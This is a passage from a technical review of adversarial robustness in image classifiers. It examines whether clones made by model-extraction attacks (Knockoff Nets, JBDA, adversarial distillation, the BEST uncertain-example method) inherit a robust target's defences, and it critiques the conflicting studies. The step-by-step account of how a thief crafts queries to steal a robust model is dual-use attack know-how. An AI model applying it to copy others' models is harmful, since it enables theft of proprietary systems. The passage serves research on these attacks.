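The teacher misclassified 19.6% of its training images. Correcting these errors, by swapping the teacher's score for the wrong class with its score for the right one, raised the student's clean accuracy by 14 points but removed its robustness. One explanation is that an image the teacher mislabels lies on the wrong side of the teacher's boundary, so the error shows roughly where that boundary runs. Correcting the label forces the student to put its own boundary somewhere else.

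Seguin and colleagues also found that when teachers were trained for longer, they stayed robust but their students no longer became robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses this kind of failure mathematically.

Boundary shape describes what a clone has to get right. But to explain why training on some points leads to the right answers at others, researchers have looked at which image patterns the clone relies on.

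### Robust and fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change δ:

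$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

Suppose two features, one robust and one fragile, both equal +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and an attacker can shift the robust one by up to 0.3 and the fragile one by up to 1.5. Let y be the label, also +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and f the feature's value. In the worst case, y·f falls from 1 to 0.7 for the robust feature and to −0.5 for the fragile one, which then indicates the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favours either feature, but adversarial training penalises reliance on the fragile one.

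This would explain why a clone can match a robust target on ordinary images without being robust. The target ignores the fragile feature, but on ordinary images that feature still correlates with the class, and so with the target's answers. The clone can therefore learn to predict those answers from the fragile feature, which an attacker can change to fool the clone. To stop relying on the feature, the clone needs training images on which the feature changes but the target's answer does not.

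Ilyas and colleagues built a training set along these lines. For each CIFAR-10 image x, they took an unrelated training image and altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image x's label, so any fragile features left over from the unrelated image have no connection with the label. They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. Their tests limited the square root of the summed squared changes an attacker could make to the pixel values, which ran from 0 to 1.

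| Training | Clean accuracy | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network never trained on adversarial examples, so its robustness came from the rebuilt images. The results were the same when the new network and the source network had different architectures, so the images probably did not just encode the source's weights. Ilyas and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of distillation. A thief with only query access could not use it, because it requires access to the target's hidden layer.

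"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also showed how readily ordinary training picks up fragile features. The experiment changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then used that class as the label. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a human, but a network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly.

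The account is weaker on how much robustness features can pass on. In the table above, training on the rebuilt images preserves 58% of the source network's robust accuracy at the smaller limit and 31% at the larger one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with per-pixel changes of up to 4/255, half the usual limit. One network trained on rebuilt images scored 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, far below what adversarial training achieves. They conclude that robust features alone don't make a model robust, though they found that the choice of data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips) makes a large difference.

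Some adversarial examples may not involve features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. A clone has its own weights, so it could have blind spots that its target lacks, even if it learned the target's features well.

### Matching input gradients

A third explanation concerns the input gradient, which measures how fast a model's output changes with each pixel value. In the two-dimensional example, let the target's score be u, with positive values meaning "dog". At the cat (−2, 0), the score is −2 and its slope is 1, so the boundary is two units away. A clone could have the same score there, and hence the same probabilities, but a slope of 5. Its boundary would be 0.4 units away, well inside the square. If the slopes also match, and both scores are linear across the square, the boundaries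 coincide.

*What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) had already used input gradients to transfer robustness between tasks and between architectures. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, added a direct penalty to the usual distillation loss:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(f_C(x),y)-\nabla_x L(f_T(x),y)\big\|_2,$$

where f_C and f_T are the outputs of student and teacher, L is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets the penalty's weight. They also offer a proof that a student trained this way has at least the teacher's certified robustness, meaning robustness that someone can prove rather than merely fail to break. The proof assumes a perfect student, whose total training loss is zero on every image, and networks that are exactly linear throughout the certified region. Equal outputs and equal gradients at the centre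 then give equal outputs everywhere in the region, which makes D zero there.

There are two gaps in the proof. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the class scores:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_j (p_j-\mathbf 1[j=y])\,\nabla_x z_j.$$

Shao and colleagues infer from equal weighted sums that each class's gradients are equal, which doesn't follow when there are more than two classes. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 60% and two others have 20% each, so the weights are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Adding any vector to the gradient of one wrong class and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, but can move a boundary much closer. The assumptions also conflict, because a total loss of zero requires the correct class to have a probability of exactly 1, which makes all the weights zero, so the penalty no longer constrains the gradients. Matching the gradient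 of each class score separately would fix the argument, but only for linear networks.

Robust networks do come close to linearity. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) found that a linear approximation stays accurate throughout adversarial training and gets steadily worse during ordinary training. Shao and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't assume linearity. At any point of the box, the losses of student and teacher differ by at most

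$$\gamma_C+\gamma_T+L(f_C(x),y)+L(f_T(x),y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(f_C(x),y)-\nabla_x L(f_T(x),y)\|,$$

where γ_C and γ_T are the largest departures of each model's loss from its linear approximation. They measured these quantities for MobileNetV2 students of a WideResNet trained with TRADES, which itself scored 56.68% under PGD-20:

| Training of the student (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Departure from linearity | Gradient difference |
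|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 91.82% | 0.00% | 21.7 | 4.10 |
| Teacher's outputs, clean images | 92.56% | 5.97% | 10.3 | 1.96 |
| The same, with gradient matching | 93.03% | 17.81% | 4.9 | 0.59 |
| Teacher's outputs, adversarial images | 91.65% | 20.73% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| The same, with gradient matching | 90.67% | 27.50% | 2.4 | 0.38 |

The more robust students are closer to linear and have gradients closer to the teacher's. But the bound is useless as a guarantee. A loss above 0.69 means the correct class has a probability below one half, so the label may be wrong. Even the smallest departure from linearity here is 2.4.

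Results on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, show that a gradient describes a model's behavior only close to the input where it is computed. With a change of at most 0.001 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a ResNet-18 student trained with gradient matching scored 45.9% under AutoAttack, and its teacher scored 47.5%. At 0.005, the student scored 19.1% and the teacher 35.0%. At 0.01, only about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, they scored 3.9% and 30.0%.

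A student can also be more robust than its teacher. An ordinarily trained vision transformer scored 6.0% at a limit of 0.003, while a ResNet-18 trained to match its gradients scored 25.0%. The student can't have copied robustness its teacher lacked, so the gradient-matching penalty probably also smooths the student directly.

A thief doesn't receive the target's gradients. With soft labels, they could estimate the gradients by changing one pixel value at a time, but that would take 3,072 extra queries for each CIFAR-10 image. The table suggests that estimating them is unnecessary. The student in the fourth row learned to answer each adversarial image the way the teacher answered the unaltered original. Its gradients ended up as close to the teacher's as those of the student with the explicit penalty, even though it never used the teacher's gradients.

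Gradient matching also looks better in that table than it would against a stronger baseline. Every student in the table that had a teacher was also trained on the true labels, which had the same weight as the teacher's outputs. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a TRADES WideResNet with the same clean accuracy, 84.92%, into the same kind of student, using only clean images and the teacher's outputs. The student scored 21.69% under PGD-20, more than gradient matching achieved on clean images, though its clean accuracy was only 85.6%. They also found that robustness fell rapidly as they gave the true labels more weight. This fits what Seguin and colleagues saw when they corrected their teacher's errors, where true labels pulled the student's boundary away from the teacher's.

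## Stealing with ordinary images: two conflicting results

The students in those distillation experiments learned from the teacher's training images. A thief seldom has these, and the simplest alternative is to send the target other ordinary, unaltered images. Two studies measured how robust the resulting clones are and got opposite results. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and de Magalhães report that robust targets are easier to copy than ordinary targets, and that clones of robust targets are robust too. Li and colleagues found that such clones have almost no robustness.

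### Copying with Knockoff Nets

Khaled and colleagues used Knockoff Nets, an attack that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced in 2019. It follows the usual extraction procedure, with public images as queries, and these don't have to belong to any of the target's classes. In one version, a reinforcement-learning program picks the images that help the clone most. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model stealing, describes Knockoff Nets as a strong baseline when the query images resemble the target's training data.

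The queries in this experiment did not closely resemble the target's training data. The most detailed results are for SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers with one class for each of the ten digits. The queries were ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so the target returned digit probabilities for pictures of animals and objects. The target was a ResNet-34, and the clone was a VGG-16 trained on up to 50,000 soft labels. Khaled and colleagues also ran the attack on a CIFAR-10 target, and they copied a small classifier of handwritten digits by sending it pictures of clothes.

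To make a robust target, they altered the training images with PGD or FGSM, the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, added the altered images to the training set, and retrained the network. For SVHN, they list budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 (roughly 8/255 to 38/255).

### Are robust targets easier to copy?

The SVHN results compare one ordinary target with eight retrained ones:

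| Target's extra training images | Target's clean accuracy | Clone, 15,000 queries | Clone, 25,000 queries | Clone, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.14% | 57.17% | 71.65% | 84.29% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 96.33% | 59.36% | 72.08% | 85.69% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 96.54% | 61.07% | 76.34% | 86.46% |
| FGSM, 0.10 | 96.41% | 62.91% | 78.12% | 86.36% |
| FGSM, 0.15 | 96.37% | 61.48% | 75.52% | 84.07% |
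| PGD, 0.03 | 96.53% | 59.36% | 72.08% | 84.57% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 96.40% | 63.09% | 75.21% | 86.76% |
| PGD, 0.10 | 96.47% | 65.39% | 76.26% | 85.72% |
| PGD, 0.15 | 96.42% | 62.76% | 74.81% | 84.81% |

With 15,000 queries, the best clone of a retrained target is 8.2 points more accurate than the clone of the ordinary target. With 50,000 queries, the largest gain is 2.5 points, and one retrained target gives a slightly worse clone. The average gain falls from 4.8 points to 3.4 and then 1.3 as the number of queries grows. Agreement between clones and their targets follows the same pattern, because the targets are right on about 96% of the test images.

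Khaled and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement, with less than 0.75 times the queries. The largest ratio in the SVHN figures is 1.14, so the 1.2 must come from another dataset or query budget. The saving in queries is plausible. One retrained target gave a clone with 78.12% accuracy after 25,000 queries, while linear interpolation between the ordinary target's results suggests it would take about 38,000 queries to reach the same accuracy.

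Some of the advantage may be noise. Each target and budget has only one figure, with no measure of how much repeated runs differ. All eight retrained targets beat the ordinary one at 15,000 and 25,000 queries, but every comparison uses the same ordinary target, so a poor run on that target would make all eight look better. The FGSM and PGD rows for 0.03 are identical at both budgets, including the agreement figures, which suggests a copying error.

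If the effect is real, one possible cause is that robust networks reveal more in their soft labels. Seguin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have lower top scores than ordinary ones and smaller gaps between the top two scores. Because their probabilities are less concentrated on one class, each answer contains more information about the other classes. This would matter most when the thief has few answers, which is where Khaled and colleagues found the largest gains. But their retrained targets had also been trained on more images than the ordinary one. They did not compare them with a target retrained on, say, randomly altered images, so the extra data could be responsible instead.

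Targets with normal adversarial training may show the opposite, because that training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 targets with clean accuracies from 91.76% to 97.14%. Clones agreed more often with the more accurate targets, because they reproduced a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. By that reasoning, a robust target that is right on 83% of images should be harder to match than an ordinary one that is right on 95%. The SVHN experiment can't test this, because all nine targets were almost equally accurate.

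### Clones without robustness

Khaled and colleagues also claim that the clones of retrained targets were as robust as the targets, and more robust than the clone of an ordinary target. They measured robustness with FGSM and PGD images at several budgets and did not use AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues' clones, by contrast, had almost no robustness under AutoAttack, as the previous section described. They also did poorly under PGD-20, a weaker attack, where the soft-label clone scored 1.80% and the hard-label clone 3.22%, against 51.62% for the target. A Knockoff Nets clone trained with hard labels was also close to zero under PGD-20. So the lack of an AutoAttack test does not by itself explain why the two studies disagree.

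Differences between the networks don't explain the conflict either. Li and colleagues repeated the simple attack with other targets and clones. In eleven pairings with ResNet, WideResNet and VGG clones, soft labels produced clones with 69% to 81% clean accuracy, but none scored above 0.82% under AutoAttack. With hard labels, the highest AutoAttack score was 5.42%, for a VGG clone. These figures are from the last training epoch. Choosing the epoch with the highest PGD score would have been misleading, because some VGG clones scored 10% when their clean accuracy was also only 10%. A network that gives every image the same label gets that score, and no attack can lower it.

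Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* that most existing attacks reproduce a target model's accuracy but not its robustness.

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Khaled and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target's training | Ordinary images plus adversarial images made beforehand | Adversarial images recomputed throughout training |
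| Images sent | Up to 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, reused with random changes |
| Answers | Soft labels | Soft labels or hard labels |
| Test of the clone | FGSM and PGD images, apparently made against the target | PGD and AutoAttack images made against the clone |

The type of label the thief receives probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Li and colleagues' clones were even less robust with soft labels than with hard ones. A shortage of queries probably doesn't either, because their thief sent all 5,000 images again in each of 200 training epochs, for up to a million queries. However, it used far fewer different photographs than Khaled and colleagues did.

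### Attacking the target or the clone

The last row of the table probably matters most. An attacker can make adversarial images using the clone's own gradients (a direct attack), or make them against another network and then show them to the clone (a transferred attack). Each gives an upper bound on the clone's robust accuracy, but the bound from a transferred attack can be very loose.

Suppose an image has two values, u and v, and a positive score means "dog" while a negative score means "cat". The target's score is u and the clone's is u + 5v. On ordinary images v is 0, so the two models give identical scores. Take a cat at (−2, 0) and let the attacker change each value by up to 1. An attack on the target raises u to −1 and leaves v at 0, because v has no effect on the target's score. Both models give this image a score of −1 and still classify it as a cat, so both seem robust. A direct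 attack on the clone also raises v to 1, so the clone's score becomes −1 + 5 = 4 and it classifies the image as a dog.

Khaled and colleagues most likely tested their clones with a transferred attack, though their method description does not specify which network supplied the gradients. They tested all the models on "several sets of adversarial examples", which suggests ready-made images rather than a fresh attack on each clone. Their discussion of why the clones were hard to fool is clearer, as they write that the images were "crafted to evade the classification of the victim", meaning the target. They also argue that a clone trained on images from a different source is less affected by attacks aimed at the target, which fits this reading. That would mean the attack failed to transfer, which is different from the clone being robust.

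The comparison with the ordinary target's clone is inconclusive. If all the models were tested on one set of images made against the ordinary target, that target's clone would do worst simply because it most resembles that target. If each target had its own set, the clones were tested on different images and their scores are not comparable.

In Li and colleagues' results, a clone's measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. They tested clones from their own extraction method, which queries near the decision boundary, on adversarial images made against the robust target. The clones' accuracy on these images was close to the target's. But under a direct PGD-20 attack, a ResNet-18 clone's accuracy was only 29.88%, almost 22 points below the target's. If they had tested only with transferred images, the clone would have seemed to inherit nearly all of the target's robustness.

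Transferred attacks are especially weak against robust networks. Djilani and colleagues report results for nine black-box attacks, most of which use images made to fool another network. The attacks succeeded between 0.98% and 3.56% of the time on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, while the best of them succeeded 99.95% of the time on an ordinary one.

### The precedent of defensive distillation

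Khaled and colleagues compare their result to defensive distillation, a defence Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. The model's owner trains a network normally, records its class probabilities for the training images, and trains a second network of the same design using those probabilities as labels. During this second training, the owner divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. As in model extraction, one network is trained on another's outputs, but here the owner does the training and uses the original training images.

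The defence looked very strong at first, reducing the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also withstood FGSM.

But the defence only made adversarial images harder to find. The second network learns to give sensible probabilities after its logits are divided by the temperature. The owner skips that division when using the network, so with a training temperature of 100 the logits are 100 times larger, and the attacker's gradient disappears for the same reason as in the earlier example of rescaled logits. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classes the defence as gradient masking.

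Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits again before computing the gradient and making two other small changes. On handwritten digits, the modified attack made the network predict a chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of pixels on average. Their new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) succeeded on every image, with or without the defence. Goldblum and colleagues later distilled an ordinary ResNet-18 at a temperature of 30, and the student scored 0.0% under PGD-20.

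Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence by transferring adversarial images that another network misclassified with high confidence. Transferred attacks are therefore a useful check for gradient masking. If they fool a network that a direct attack could not, the direct attack was too weak. But a network that resists them, as Khaled and colleagues' clones seem to have done, may still be easy to fool directly.

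A model copied from an adversarially trained target might acquire some of the target's robustness. The precedent of defensive distillation doesn't rule this out, because that method starts from a network that has no robustness to transfer.

### Were the retrained targets robust?

It is also unclear how robust Khaled and colleagues' targets were. They made their adversarial images before retraining, instead of recomputing them as the network changed. A network can learn to classify those images correctly and still misclassify other points in the same boxes, as happened to the networks Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step images at larger budgets.

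The targets' clean accuracy is another reason for doubt, because it rose slightly in all eight cases, even at 38/255, almost five times the usual budget. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. House numbers are easier to classify than CIFAR-10's photographs, so a smaller loss would not be surprising, but a gain at every budget suggests that retraining did much less than full adversarial training would have.

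Khaled and colleagues' experiment therefore supports only a modest version of their first claim, that copying a target retrained on ready-made adversarial images may take fewer queries. It provides no reliable evidence that the clones were robust. To test this, they would have to attack both the targets and the clones directly.

### When ordinary images are enough

Li and colleagues' negative result is much better supported, but their explanation for it is too broad. They attribute the failure to earlier work showing that nobody can train a robust model from clean images alone. That may hold for training on true labels, but a robust network's answers contain more information. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 using only clean CIFAR-10 images. Under direct PGD-20 attacks, the teacher scored 44.46%, a ResNet-18 student 40.13% and a smaller MobileNetV2 student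 38.21%. Seguin and colleagues' student also kept most of its teacher's robustness when tested with two of AutoAttack's attacks, so a weak test does not explain the transfer.

Another teacher, an adversarially trained WideResNet with almost the same robust accuracy (45.75%), produced a student with a robust accuracy of only 5.46%.

Goldblum and colleagues had soft labels for all 50,000 images the teacher had trained on. Li and colleagues' thief had 5,000 images the target had never seen, and started from a network pre-trained in the ordinary way, which may already have relied on fragile features. Either difference could explain why the thief's clones had so little robustness, but neither study varied them one at a time for clones trained on ordinary images. Li and colleagues did show that a thief with a few thousand ordinary images can copy most of a robust target's clean accuracy and still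 end up with a clone that almost any direct attack defeats.

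## Querying near the decision boundary

An attacker with only a few thousand images can learn more from them by altering each one before sending it, because the answers then show how the target behaves around each image. Adversarial examples suit this purpose because they lie in the box around the original and the clone gets them wrong. Clones trained on them become fairly robust, but they lose clean accuracy, and their robustness often declines again before training ends. Li and colleagues designed the Boundary Entropy Searching Thief (BEST) attack to avoid both problems.

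### The Jacobian-based attack

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had already used a partly trained clone to construct queries. Their thief starts with a very small set, such as ten pictures of each handwritten digit, asks the target for labels and trains a first clone. For every image x in the set, the thief then makes a new one,

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big),$$

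where c is the class the target gave x, F_c is the clone's score for that class, and λ is the step size. The thief keeps the old images, so 100 images become 200 after one round and 1,600 after four. After each round, the thief gets labels for the new images and trains the clone again. The method's name, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), refers to the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

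Papernot and colleagues wanted a clone on which they could make adversarial images that would also fool the target, not one that copied the target's robustness. Of these images, 84.24% fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind. They designed JBDA to approximate the target's boundaries with few queries rather than to maximise accuracy. Li and colleagues describe JBDA's images as very close to one-step adversarial examples. With a positive λ, however, the formula raises the clone's score for class c, which usually moves the image away from the clone's boundary.

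Li and colleagues also tried CloudLeak, an attack that makes its adversarial images only once, using a separate network. The resulting clones were about as accurate as clones trained on ordinary images, and their robustness was about as low. This suggests the thief has to keep making new adversarial queries as the clone learns.

### Three distillation methods as baselines

Adversarial distillation offers a ready-made way to do this. The student makes an adversarial version x′ of a training image x, using its own gradients, and learns to answer x′ the way the teacher answers x. The usual measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

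$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only when the lists are identical.

Goldblum and colleagues' version, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), minimises KL(S(x′), T(x)), where S and T are the student's and teacher's outputs. It can also include a term for the true label on the clean image. A MobileNetV2 student trained this way scored 50.22% under PGD-20, almost 6 points more than its ResNet-18 teacher.

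Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the true labels altogether. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x),T(x))+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x)),$$

and the search for x′ also uses the teacher's soft label instead of the true one. The weight α balances clean images against adversarial ones.

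Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, noticed that a teacher misclassifies more of its student's adversarial images as training goes on. These images become harder as the student becomes more robust, and the teacher never trained on them. In their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), the student therefore relies only partly on the teacher. According to Zi and colleagues' summary of the loss, the teacher's answer has weight w = T_y(x′)^β and the student's own answer to the clean image has weight 1 − w, where T_y(x′) is the probability the teacher gives the correct class on the altered image and β is a setting. With β = 1, the teacher's answer has nine times the weight of the student's when the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and a quarter of the weight when it gives 20%.

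ARD, IAD and RSLAD all work well under the conditions they were designed for. Zi and colleagues distilled a TRADES WideResNet with 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack into a ResNet-18, using all the CIFAR-10 training images and soft labels. The students scored 49.19% with ARD, 49.10% with IAD and 51.49% with RSLAD, all with clean accuracy between 83% and 84%. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and no teacher scored 45.83%.

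To turn these methods into attacks, Li and colleagues gave them the same 5,000 images as their own thief and access only to the target's outputs. When the target returned only hard labels, they replaced the KL divergence with cross-entropy. Their appendix is unclear about which images the thief sends to the target. In one passage, the label comes from the target's output on the clean image, but another passage lists the altered images as the queries. IAD is also poorly suited to hard labels, because its weight w requires a probability that the target doesn't return.

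### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training is prone to a kind of overfitting that ordinary deep learning mostly avoids. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point a network keeps getting better on adversarial versions of its training images but worse on adversarial versions of new ones, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and ended at 48.6%. Robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

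The simplest remedy is early stopping, or using the network from its most robust epoch instead of the last one. Rice and colleagues tried several forms of regularisation and data augmentation, but none beat early stopping when training ran to the end. With early stopping alone, ordinary PGD training matched TRADES, whose published result also relied on an early checkpoint.

The causes are still under study. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cites evidence for two possibilities, memorised non-robust examples and sharp loss landscapes, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning. That is a problem for an attacker with 5,000 images, a tenth of what the owner of a CIFAR-10 model normally trains on.

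### Uncertain examples

BEST queries the target with images on which the clone cannot decide between the classes. Li and colleagues call an input x a δ-uncertain example for a model if the model's class probabilities p_i satisfy

$$\max_i p_i(x)-\min_i p_i(x)\le\delta.$$

Every image is 1-uncertain, but an image is 0-uncertain only if the model gives every class the same probability. A small δ is a strict condition because it applies to all classes, not just the top two. If a ten-class model gives cat and dog 49% each and divides the remaining 2% among the other eight classes, the image lies on the border between cat and dog, but its δ is about 0.49.

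The thief can't expect to find such images in a small collection, because a clone soon becomes confident about the images it trains on. BEST therefore makes them. With K classes, it sets a list u of equal probabilities 1/K and lowers the divergence between the clone's prediction p and this list:

$$L(x)=\mathrm{KL}(p(x),u)=\log K-H(p(x)),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, so lowering L is the same as raising the entropy. The thief first adds random noise to the image and then repeats the step

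$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

This is the PGD step with a minus sign and a different loss. The search takes ten steps of size η = 2/255 within a budget of ε = 8/255. All the gradients come from the clone, so the search itself uses no queries.

Ordinary PGD keeps increasing the loss after the image has crossed the clone's boundary, so an adversarial example can end up deep inside the wrong class. That is too far when the goal is an uncertain example, because one class would again have most of the probability.

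The thief then sends the image to the target, records the hard label and trains the clone on the pair with ordinary cross-entropy. BEST does this in batches of 128 images. Each new epoch starts from the same ordinary images but makes new uncertain examples, because the clone has changed. Li and colleagues ran it for 200 epochs. They applied random changes such as flips, rotations and noise to the images before each search, and did the same for the baselines.

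### A three-class example

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the thief has a picture of a cat. Let u and v be the changes to two of its pixel values, on the 0-to-255 scale, and let the clone's logits near this picture be

$$z_{\text{cat}}=2-0.15u,\qquad z_{\text{dog}}=1,\qquad z_{\text{ship}}=-1+0.1v.$$

For the unaltered picture, the clone gives cat 71%, dog 26% and ship 4%, so δ is 0.67 and the loss L is 0.38. Increasing u makes cat less likely, and increasing v makes ship more likely. Both changes make the probabilities more equal.

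Suppose the random noise has moved the two values to (3, −1). The first two steps take them to (5, 1) and (7, 3). The third would take them to (9, 5), but 9 is over the budget, so the projection puts the picture at (8, 5). Two more steps, each followed by a projection, bring it to (8, 8), where it stays for the rest of the search. The clone now gives dog 47%, cat 39% and ship 14%. The loss has fallen to 0.10 and δ to 0.33. The probabilities can't get closer to equal unless the picture leaves the box.

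The clone is vulnerable at this picture because its prediction changes from cat to dog once u passes 6.7, which is within the budget. If the target is robust here, it returns the label "cat". Training on that label raises the clone's logit for cat and lowers the others, in proportion to the clone's error on each class. If the update adds 0.31 to the cat logit and subtracts 0.24 from dog and 0.07 from ship everywhere near the picture, the border between cat and dog moves from u = 6.7 to u = 10.3. That is outside the budget, so the clone is now robust at this picture too.

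If the target answers "dog" instead, the same kind of update moves the clone's border inwards, to about u = 3.6. The thief has then copied a weak point of the target, which improves the clone's agreement with the target but not its robustness.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The target in the main experiment is the adversarially trained ResNet-18 from the earlier comparisons, with 82.92% clean accuracy and 47.90% under AutoAttack. The clone is also a ResNet-18. Li and colleagues report both the epoch with the highest PGD-20 score and the last epoch:

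| Attack | Labels | Clean, most robust epoch | AutoAttack, most robust epoch | Clean, last epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Hard | 58.74% | 3.70% | 74.12% | 1.92% |
| JBDA | Hard | 64.20% | 15.42% | 63.96% | 12.08% |
| ARD | Hard | 57.82% | 27.94% | 51.86% | 18.38% |
| IAD | Hard | 55.10% | 28.08% | 52.86% | 19.34% |
| RSLAD | Hard | 54.72% | 28.18% | 53.44% | 21.08% |
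| JBDA | Soft | 69.74% | 7.94% | 67.78% | 5.76% |
| ARD | Soft | 67.36% | 26.98% | 64.10% | 22.98% |
| IAD | Soft | 63.90% | 24.68% | 58.18% | 18.42% |
| RSLAD | Soft | 66.16% | 24.88% | 60.40% | 17.98% |
| BEST | Hard | 71.24% | 29.20% | 71.50% | 29.12% |

At its most robust epoch, the BEST clone has 86% of the target's clean accuracy and 61% of its robust accuracy. It is 13 to 17 points more accurate on clean images than the distillation clones trained with hard labels. Its robust accuracy at that epoch is only about one point higher than theirs, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 5,000 test images.

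By the last epoch, the ARD clone trained with hard labels has lost 9.6 points of robust accuracy from its peak, while the BEST clone has lost 0.1. This gives BEST a practical advantage, because a thief using ARD has to stop training at the right time. The advantage isn't decisive, since the thief has the clone's parameters and could look for the best epoch by attacking the clone on a few held-out images after each one.

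The choice of attack also affects measured robustness. Under PGD-20, the ARD clone with soft labels scores 30.52%, slightly above the BEST clone's 29.88%. AutoAttack lowers the ARD clone's score by 3.5 points and the BEST clone's by 0.7, which reverses the order. PGD-20 is most misleading for a VGG clone made with JBDA, which scores 32.06% under PGD-20 and 17.36% under AutoAttack.

### Where the baselines are more robust

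The main text reports the comparison most favourable to BEST. The appendix covers 16 pairings of four targets with four clone architectures. At the most robust epoch, at least one distillation method beats BEST under AutoAttack in 15 of them. The exception is the main-text pairing, shown in the table above.

The gap is widest for MobileNet clones. With the same ResNet-18 target and hard labels, ARD produces a MobileNet with 30.00% robust accuracy, while BEST produces one with 25.72%. The BEST clone is more accurate on clean images, at 68.50% against 57.30% for the ARD clone. RSLAD with soft labels falls between them on both measures, with 64.22% clean accuracy and 27.58% robust accuracy, and some thieves might prefer that to either.

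BEST does better at the last epoch, where it has the highest robust accuracy in 12 of the 16 pairings. But it still shows some robust overfitting, with its MobileNet and VGG clones of the ResNet-18 target each losing about two points after their peak.

BEST therefore doesn't generally extract more robustness than the distillation methods. Its clones have higher clean accuracy than those of the other methods that transfer substantial robustness, and they usually keep their robustness to the end of training.

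Li and colleagues attribute both advantages to the absence of "robust features" in uncertain examples. They use the term to mean high confidence in the correct class, which they say adversarial examples have, but Ilyas and colleagues meant something different by it. The experiments compare whole methods without isolating such features, so they don't show that the absence of these features explains the advantages.

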